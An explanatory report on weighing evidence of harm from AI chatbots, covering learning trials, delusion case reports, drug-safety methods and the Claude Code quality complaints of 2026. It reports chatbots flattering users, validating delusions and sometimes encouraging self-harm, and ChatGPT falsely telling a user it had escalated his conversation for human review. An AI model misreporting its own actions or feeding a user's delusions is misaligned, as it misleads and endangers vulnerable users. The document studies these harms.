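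Sharma and colleagues do not call any of this confirmed harm, because they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next and usually could not tell what the user's values were. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner, gets a firm yes and leaves may have made the right decision. In the week's sample, the researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of actions in about 1 in 5,600. They think the true rates are probably higher, since a user who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude. That is plausible, but the classifier's mistakes could also have inflated the figures.

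### Good practice and poor learning

People with sound judgment can also miss a harm because they have nothing to compare their result with. Experiments on learning can supply that comparison. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

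The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, or GPT Tutor, a version that had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The researchers assigned each class as a whole to one of the three conditions, and the school had already placed pupils in classes at random.

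| Help during practice | Average practice score, out of 100 | Average exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The small difference between GPT Tutor and the control group on the exam could easily be due to chance.

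Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. Bastani and colleagues surveyed pupils at the end of each session, just after the exam. The loss among GPT Base users was easy to miss, because it averaged about five marks in 100 and no pupil knew what they would have scored without the chatbot. Pupils did know how practice had gone, but for GPT Base users that was a misleading guide to their exam results.

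The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it themselves, they got a correct answer only 51% of the time. They still attribute most of the harm to pupils using the chatbot as a crutch, and less to its errors. If they are right, a current model that rarely makes mistakes in school maths would not remove the problem and might make practice feel even more successful.

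Adult programmers were more aware of what they had missed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none had used before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. An earlier pilot with 20 programmers found a larger difference in the same direction.

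The programmers with AI also rated their own learning lower than those without it did. One wrote of feeling "lazy", and another that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. This makes the experiment a poor example of unnoticed harm. The survey came after the quiz, so struggling to find bugs in unfamiliar code could have shown the programmers how little they had learned. But the Turkish pupils had also just taken a test, so the timing can't be the whole explanation. Experienced programmers may have a better idea of what it feels like to understand a library.

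The median programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median programmer without it. Shen and Tamkin think that dealing with errors helped the group without AI learn. Errors also reveal what people have not understood, so someone whose code works at the first attempt has less reason to doubt that they understand it.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The groups that asked it only about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while those that left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. Each group had only two to seven people, and participants chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. Still, an average loss does not show that every user lost something, and users who ask for explanations may have good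 reason to be satisfied.

### How much silence and praise should count

Even when people notice a harm, their silence is weak evidence that they were not harmed, because most never report it publicly. In the earlier example of a tool with a million users, 90% of harmed users and 99.95% of the others posted no complaint. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore about 0.9, which lowers the chance that a user was harmed from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,110. A complaint raised that chance to 1 in 6.

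A listener can learn more from a user's praise than from silence, but only about harms that would have made the user less satisfied. Suppose a tool harms 10% of its users, and 80% of the unharmed users say they are satisfied. If the harmed users don't notice the harm and 80% of them also say they are satisfied, then 10% of the satisfied users have been harmed, the same share as among all users. Praise would rule out the harm only if no harmed user would say they were satisfied.

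| How the harm feels | Harmed users who say they are satisfied | Chance that a satisfied user was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 20% | 2.7% |
| Like nothing | 80% | 10% |
| Pleasant | 90% | 11% |

If a harm is unpleasant, a user's praise for an AI tool lowers the estimated probability that the harm occurred by almost three-quarters. Praise doesn't change the estimate if users can't feel the harm, and it raises the estimate very slightly if they enjoy the harm, as they can with flattery. Delusional episodes are an extreme case of unnoticed harm, because people having them often no longer realize that they are ill.

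A listener can therefore trust Numeric Citizen's report that the apps are useful and that building them was satisfying. The post is much weaker evidence about anything the blogger has no way to see. For example, someone who does not know the apps' programming languages cannot easily tell whether the code is secure.

Not every unnoticed loss is a harm. Numeric Citizen learned less about programming than someone who wrote the apps by hand would have, but the blogger wanted the apps, whereas the Turkish pupils were there to learn maths. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. They don't count the loss when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

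### Why a claim of unnoticed harm needs an outside measure

It would be easy to abuse this reasoning. A critic who is sure that AI hurts people could take complaints as proof and contentment as a symptom, and then nothing a user said could ever count against the critic. Some listeners dismissed people who were attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o in much this way. The rules of probability do not allow it, because the chance of harm before a user speaks has to be the average of the chances afterwards:

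chance of harm = (chance if satisfied × share satisfied) + (chance if dissatisfied × share dissatisfied)

In the last row of the table, a satisfied user has an 11% chance of having been harmed, compared with 10% for users in general. A dissatisfied user's chance must therefore be below 10%, and it is about 5%. So a critic who treats praise as a sign that a chatbot is flattering the user must also treat a complaint as some evidence that it isn't.

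Users can be wrong about a benefit without being harmed. The pupils who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done, but they did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised without AI. Someone who knew only that they were too optimistic might have grouped them with the pupils who used GPT Base, who scored lower than those who had practised without AI.

Some satisfied users are right that an AI tool helped them. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class and felt more engaged. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who practised maths with help written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without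 help. These tools differed from GPT Base, so the results do not contradict the Turkish trial. But it took a test with a comparison group to tell the Harvard students from the pupils with GPT Base, because asking them whether they had learned less would not have shown the difference.

Harm that users do not notice has to be tested for, because observers can misjudge it too. A Knowledge at Wharton article on the Turkish trial describes the students as too optimistic about their learning and the teachers as overly concerned and inclined to dismiss the advantages of AI. Neither a pupil who feels they are learning nor a teacher who suspects otherwise has seen how the pupil would have done without the chatbot.

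It takes some effort to keep the comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Such cheating makes the two groups more alike, which can hide a real harm. Wilson's coin toss would have the same problem if he opened Claude in a month when he had promised not to.

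An exam can measure what someone has learned about maths or Trio, but advice about a marriage or a quarrel with a friend is harder to assess from outside. Cheng and colleagues relied on the votes of strangers, who had read only one side of the story. Sharma and colleagues define the harm by the user's own values, so a stranger's disapproval would not establish it. The best available measure may be a later self-report from the same person, made once they know how things turned out and the chatbot's encouragement has worn off. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow users over several conversations, which could begin to collect such reports from people who never thought to complain.

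## Case reports and collections of harm reports

From August 2025 to February 2026, the Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people who say AI has harmed them, used a form on its website to collect written accounts of past bad experiences with chatbots. A team led from King's College London published an analysis of 185 of these accounts in September 2026. They describe much worse harms than David Wilson's lost evenings, including delusions, hospital stays and deaths.

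### 185 accounts sent to a support group

The group received 137 responses from users and 100 from people who knew a user, mostly close relatives and partners. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) excluded duplicates and responses with too little detail, leaving 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. The group had removed names and contact details before sharing the responses, so the researchers could not ask follow-up questions or confirm a diagnosis.

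Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. The raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). In 47 of those 102, the person believed that the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 accounts, 39 mentioned admission to hospital and 31 mentioned the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

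It is hard to tell from a few sentences whether someone is deluded. "He thinks ChatGPT is alive" could describe a fixed false belief or a passing enthusiasm. The first two raters gave the same answer about delusions for 70.8% of accounts, but raters who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

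A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For delusions, kappa was 0.52, roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which implies a chance agreement of about 39%. The raters disagreed about some 54 accounts, though many of these disagreements may only have been between "present" and "possibly mentioned". Other raters could easily have produced a figure several points away from 55.1%. Agreement on whether an account described the first appearance of a new mental illness was lower still, with a kappa of 0.35. The low agreement matters because this question bears directly on whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

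Morrin and colleagues call their results "preliminary signal detection" and warn against using them to estimate prevalence or establish a cause. The 55.1% is a share of people who filled in a form about harm, and a support group for people with eating disorders would have collected a different mix of reports. The dates are also hard to interpret. In the 86 accounts with a start date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and this sycophancy might explain the cluster. But chatbot use was also growing, and a form that opened in August 2025 would tend to attract people whose problems were recent.

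### Why users and relatives described different harms

The first-hand and second-hand accounts differ a great deal on some points and hardly at all on others.

| Feature | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
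| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

The gap is 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight (failing to recognise that one is unwell). Morrin and colleagues suggest that impaired insight may explain part of the difference, because deluded users may leave their delusions out of their accounts. They also suggest that the second-hand accounts may describe more severe or conspicuous cases.

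Hospital admissions appear at almost the same rate in both sets of accounts. If relatives had been describing much sicker people, their accounts should have included more admissions, so severity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The two survey forms also had different questions. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves and listed isolation again among the harms to tick. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, and few of these accounts mention one. The resulting gap in reported diagnoses, about 46 points, is nearly as large as the gap for isolation, so the choice of questions could account for much of the apparent disagreement between users and their families.

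Some of the difference probably comes from what each person could see. A user who talks to a chatbot all day may not feel isolated, while their partner can see that the user has stopped talking to them. The partner usually hasn't read the conversation, which would explain why hardly any second-hand accounts say that the chatbot encouraged harm. A relative is therefore often the better witness to how the user's behaviour changed, and the user to what the chatbot wrote. Comparing both people's accounts of the same episode would be the best test of this, but anonymous reports are hard to pair.

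### What a transcript adds

A transcript is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than either witness's account. Allan Brooks, who owns a small business in Canada and had no history of mental illness, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over several weeks in May 2025. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the conversation with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

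Near the end of the conversation, Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions and told it that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. A few hours later it said that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that human review was pending. Although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he found these messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now escalate conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it could not. A reader can accept that ChatGPT misinformed Brooks without judging his honesty, memory or state of mind.

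Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological effects and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The next was a general message about chatbot errors. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

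Adler then ran the conversation through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. These figures are hard to judge without the same measurement for ordinary users. Brooks's 85% would be unremarkable if the classifiers also marked 80% of messages in long, harmless conversations as unwavering agreement, but if they marked only 20%, such messages would be about four times as common in his conversation.

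In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Some users uploaded their own logs, and others shared them through the Human Line Project. Google's Gemini model labelled every message using 28 categories. The researchers checked a sample of 560 labels by hand and agreed with 77.9% of them.

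More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. The researchers read every message that Gemini flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones, so unchecked counts can be misleading. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about a tenth.

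All 19 logs contained signs of delusion because Moore and colleagues included only logs that did. They also left out logs they could not read and eight in other languages. They had no comparison group, and they say that several of their categories also describe things that happen in harmless conversations.

The logs strengthen the users' reports because they show how much people used the chatbot and what it told them. For some participants, journalists had also separately confirmed events that the logs described. In the earlier worked example, a supporting transcript was 20 times more common among true posts than among mistaken ones. A complete log could easily justify a factor that large for the claim that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but the factor should be much smaller for the claim that the chatbot caused it.

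The 185 accounts, the 19 logs and Brooks's case are also not fully independent evidence. The Human Line Project collected the accounts and supplied some of the logs, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find participants.

### Causes outside the conversation

A transcript is a poor guide to the user's mental state. Morrin (2026) points out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar things while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt. The transcript also leaves out most of what was happening in the user's life.

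*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had told her falsely that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

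The transcript seems to fit her delusions closely. But she was also drinking strong energy drinks, had a family history of mood disorder, and probably had a viral infection. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The transcript is therefore good evidence of where some of her beliefs came from, but much weaker evidence of why she became manic. Aquilina regards chatbot access as a risk in combination with other factors, and the case supports no stronger claim.

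In other cases the illness clearly came first or had another likely cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages about his mission. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after his diagnosis, but someone who read only the chatbot logs might have concluded that his delusions began in those conversations. A chatbot can still worsen or prolong an illness it did not start. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attribute a man's mania to a substance, but the chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice.

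Doctors' notes suggest that this is the more common pattern. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18, had become the object of a delusion in six, and had set off symptoms in three previously healthy people. They based these judgments on notes and used categories that have not been clinically validated. Their search would also have missed cases where the doctor never asked about chatbots.

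Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. This does not show that the chatbot caused it, because psychosis can develop for weeks or months before a diagnosis, and heavy chatbot use may be one of its early signs. The same problem arises with medicines. A person with an undiagnosed brain tumour may take painkillers for the headaches it causes, so the painkillers appear to have come before the tumour.

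### Tests from drug safety

Drug regulators have long experience with reports that are worrying, incomplete and possibly mistaken. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors and patients can report any reaction they suspect it caused, and manufacturers have to pass on reports they receive. Nobody has to prove first that the medicine was the cause. In the United States, these reports go into the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System. Spontaneous reporting, as this is called, is meant to find safety signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible harm and call for investigation. The next step may be a closer look at the cases, a study with a comparison group or a warning on the label.

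The Human Line Project's form works similarly, but it belongs to a support group with no power to demand a manufacturer's data. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised reports, including borderline cases, with researchers and public health authorities. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected episodes, ask patients to donate their transcripts and, where possible, link these to health records.

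**Stopping and restarting.** When doctors suspect a drug reaction, they ask whether it faded after the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient took it again. If both happened, coincidence is less likely. With chatbots, the first question is often hard to answer because people get other help at the same time as they stop. The 13-year-old's parents confiscated her phone, but doctors also gave her an antipsychotic and a sedative, and her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment. Brooks escaped his delusion with the help of Google's Gemini and was still talking to ChatGPT afterwards, so his recovery cannot have resulted from stopping.

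Restarting would be unethical after a psychotic episode but reasonable after a milder complaint, and Wilson's coin toss would amount to stopping and restarting many times. But the chatbot may have changed between uses, because an AI company can update a model overnight without the user noticing, whereas the pills in a patient's cupboard stay the same. In April 2025, the month of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. If someone had quit in March and returned in May, a relapse might have been due to the new features, and the absence of a relapse might have meant only that some other fault had gone. Two people using the same version on the same day may also get different replies, because the replies depend on their earlier conversations. A useful report would record the model and the date, much as a drug report records the batch. Moore and colleagues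 could not identify the model for nine of their 19 users, even with the logs.

The **Naranjo scale** is a ten-question checklist that doctors often use to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". An unknown answer scores 0. The table shows a worked example from *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* beside a rough scoring of Brooks's case from the published accounts.

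| Question | Yes | No | Cycloserine patient | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it begin after exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
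| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had a similar drug caused it before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 3 |

Both cases score as "possible", but each would be "probable" if other causes could be ruled out. The tuberculosis patient was taking other drugs that affect the brain. If the doctors had been able to rule those out, the score would have been 7. Brooks's score would rise from 3 to 5 if someone could rule out every other cause of his delusion, but his lack of psychiatric history is not enough to do that.

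The bar for "possible" is also very low, since almost anyone who became ill after starting to use a chatbot, and who kept the log, would score 3. The blood test has no equivalent for a chatbot, and the dose is hard to define because 300 hours in one unbroken conversation may have effects that 300 short conversations would not. The placebo question is more promising, because researchers could give volunteers either a flattering or a plainer version of a chatbot without telling them which. Morrin suggests supervised experiments with different levels of sycophancy.

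**Comparing products.** Regulators rarely know how many people took a drug and had no reaction. One way round this is to ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug:

proportional reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that concern the reaction / same share for other products

Suppose a shared database holds 1,000 complaints about one chatbot, 30 of them about delusions, and 4,000 about its rivals, 40 of them about delusions. Delusions account for 3% of the first chatbot's complaints and 1% of its rivals', so the ratio is 3. Analysts often investigate a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio does not mean that users of the first chatbot are three times as likely to become deluded. If its maker fixed enough ordinary faults to halve the total to 500 complaints, and 30 people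 still reported delusions, the ratio would double to 6 with no additional harm. Press coverage linking the chatbot to delusions could also raise the ratio.

Nobody can calculate this ratio from the 185 accounts, because the Human Line Project did not collect ordinary complaints. ChatGPT appears in 68.1% of the accounts and Claude in 3.8%, but Morrin and colleagues note that this may simply reflect how many people use each one. The form for relatives also listed ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, while relatives reporting on Claude or Gemini had to choose "Other" and type the name.

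### What people collect from Reddit and the press

Reddit contains many ordinary complaints. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from 51 forums, up to June 2025. They used an AI model to sort the reported problems into the seven categories of a US government framework for AI risk. Unreliable answers were the most common complaint. Otherwise, discussions of GPT models focused more on safety and unfairness, those of Gemini on privacy and those of Claude on security. Comparing chatbots this way is like comparing reporting ratios and has the same weakness, since a product that attracts programmers may get more complaints about security however secure it is.

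The mixture is very different in forums about harm. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. Of the 1,185 posts in their breakdown of themes, 38.6% concerned what they call self-regulation difficulties, such as dependence, relapse and attempts to cut down. Posts like these are unsurprising in a forum called r/ChatbotAddiction. Many of the other posts expressed fears about extinction, jobs or fake videos rather than reporting harm to the writer.

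Researchers can still use such posts to learn what a harm is like and which questions to include in a survey. One user exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot character. Others felt manipulated or bereaved when an update changed a companion's behaviour. A researcher who had heard only about delusions might not have thought to ask about grief.

The press is more likely to report cases that end in death. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 concerned a suicide, compared with four of the Human Line Project's 185 accounts. Neither share measures how often chatbot users die by suicide. Most of the review's percentages also count articles rather than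 cases, so a case that ten newspapers covered counts ten times.

Medical reviews can also inflate the number of cases by counting items that are not patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* has a numbered table of cases that lists an expert letter about people at risk of psychosis as "Case 21" and a review of other research as "Case 22".

Chung and colleagues also recorded what evidence the articles offered. It was mainly chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles, family testimony in eight, a lawsuit or complaint in seven, and police or medical documents in only one. Journalists were fairly careful with their verbs, writing "alleged" in 33 articles and "caused" in five. But only four of the 71 articles explicitly acknowledged other explanations, and 38 gave no clear information about the person's psychiatric history.

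A screenshot in a newspaper is weaker evidence than the complete logs that Adler and Moore and colleagues read. Most of the articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded legal action mentioned lawsuits, and a family's lawyers have good reason to release the worst exchanges first. An excerpt can prove that a chatbot wrote something terrible, but readers need the rest of the conversation to learn whether it had discouraged the user 50 times before that, or what the user had asked it to pretend.

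## Complaints that were later checked against the product

An AI company can rarely tell whether its chatbot made someone ill, but it has a record of what it changed in the product and when. If users say a tool has got worse, the company can compare their complaints with that record. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this and published what they found.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began reporting that it had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by mid-April many developers were saying the agent ignored instructions, took bad shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was secretly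 rationing it.

Anthropic first attributed this largely to settings. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an "effort" setting influences how much it writes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said on Hacker News that Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium because this suited most users, that it had shown them a notice about the change, and that anyone who wanted more could raise it. As late as 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had responded to questions about the complaints by pointing to an old post in which Cherny gave the same advice. The company denied that the changes had anything to do with computing power.

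A week later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes.

| In force (2026) | Change | Who was exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | People who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
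| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Users of the three models that received it |

Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". The faults were in the program around the model, so users who blamed the model itself were mistaken. Other companies' software that used the same models directly was unaffected. But Claude Code users see only the combined output of the model and the program, which had got worse.

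The suspicion about motives is harder to settle. The bug was an accident, but Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort level to shorten long waits and make users' allowances last longer, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff". In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, the company admits that demand had strained its infrastructure but maintains that the faults had specific technical causes. Lower effort also uses less computing power, so cost may have played some part in the decision. Users could not tell the company's reasons from the careless code they saw.

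### Why the reports disagreed and the tests missed the faults

On 1 April, a developer who had already raised the effort setting and started a new session every morning would have avoided both of the changes then in force. A colleague who kept the default setting and went back to the previous day's session would have been exposed to both. Each could honestly have told the other that they were wrong about Claude Code. On 12 April, neither would have been exposed to any of the three changes.

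Anthropic described the bug as a "corner case" because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Some people routinely returned to such sessions. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

The bug also produced complaints that seemed unrelated. Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier edits, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Discarding the reasoning also prevented Anthropic's servers from reusing work they had already done on the conversation, and the company believes this is why other users ran through their allowances too quickly.

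Anthropic says the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. If a company usually receives between 900 and 1,100 complaints a week, a fault that adds 80 will not stand out in the total, even if it caused serious problems for those 80 people.

Anthropic's own checks had failed to prevent the problems for different reasons. Tests of medium effort had shown a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits, so the company knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. The bug got past human and automated code reviews. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop showed up only in one of a broader set of tests run after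 the complaints. Many employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had.

None of this shows whether "unusable" was a fair description. A 3% drop on one test sounds small, but the bug probably did more damage to the people it affected, and Anthropic published no comparable figure for it. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50% of tasks, so the tests are little evidence of a sudden decline.

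Benchmarks can be as misleading as complaints. On 12 April the company BridgeMind posted that Claude Opus 4.6's score on its test of false answers had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the post became one of the main pieces of evidence in the public case against Anthropic. But none of the three changes was in force that day. BridgeMind may have run the test earlier or detected some other fault, or the two results may not have been comparable.

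### An audit of 6,852 sessions

Laurenzo's complaint came with log data. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) says she filed it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and that Ben Vanik did the analysis. Vanik posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) and noted that Claude had produced it from his data. The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026, and 234,760 actions such as reading or editing a file.

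| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures strongly support users' complaint that Claude was careless. In Vanik's sessions, it increasingly changed files without looking at them first.

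The audit's explanation is much weaker. Vanik claimed that the decline matched the dates on which Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from users, starting around 5 March and finishing by 12 March. Cherny replied that this changed only the display. Vanik's own figures support Cherny, because they show that Claude's reasoning shrank before Anthropic hid it and did not shrink further afterwards. Each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length correlates closely with the length of the reasoning (0.97), so Vanik could estimate how much Claude was reasoning even when the text was hidden. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 once all the reasoning was hidden.

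Those dates also fit poorly with Anthropic's explanation. Most of the fall in reasoning and in files read came in February, before any of the three changes that the postmortem lists as causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with those causes, which is true of the kinds of symptom but not of their timing.

A more likely cause of the February decline is "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. Cherny said that Anthropic had made it the default on 9 February and that it would have affected Vanik's figures. He also read five transcripts from a user who had complained. The sessions had all been on high effort, so the lower default effort could not have caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking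 was allowing too little reasoning on some turns and said the team was investigating, but the postmortem does not mention it. Of two people in the discussion who tried switching it off, one reported a huge improvement and the other got the same poor results. Users may therefore have been right about a further fault that Anthropic has not confirmed.

The audit has other weaknesses. In early March, Vanik went from running at most three sessions at a time to running between five and ten or more, across ten projects. That could have affected the March figures, though not the drop in February. He also reports that a script he wrote to catch Claude stopping too early or disowning a mistake was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to this behaviour, so it may not have existed in the good period. The total of 173 also doesn't match the audit's own breakdowns,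 which add up to 149 by type and 176 by day.

The audit also tested whether Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. After 8 March, the estimated median was 589 characters during working hours on the US West Coast and 485 at other times, the opposite of what users had suspected. The audit still concluded that rationing was likely, because the amount of reasoning now varied more from hour to hour. Some of that variation came from very small samples, such as 13 blocks of reasoning at one in the morning. The comparison of medians did not test the rationing explanation, because the explanation was taken to fit a higher median at busy times as well as a lower one.

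### An earlier run of faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, said that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month, and that a second bug had affected another model as well. The company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find both bugs.

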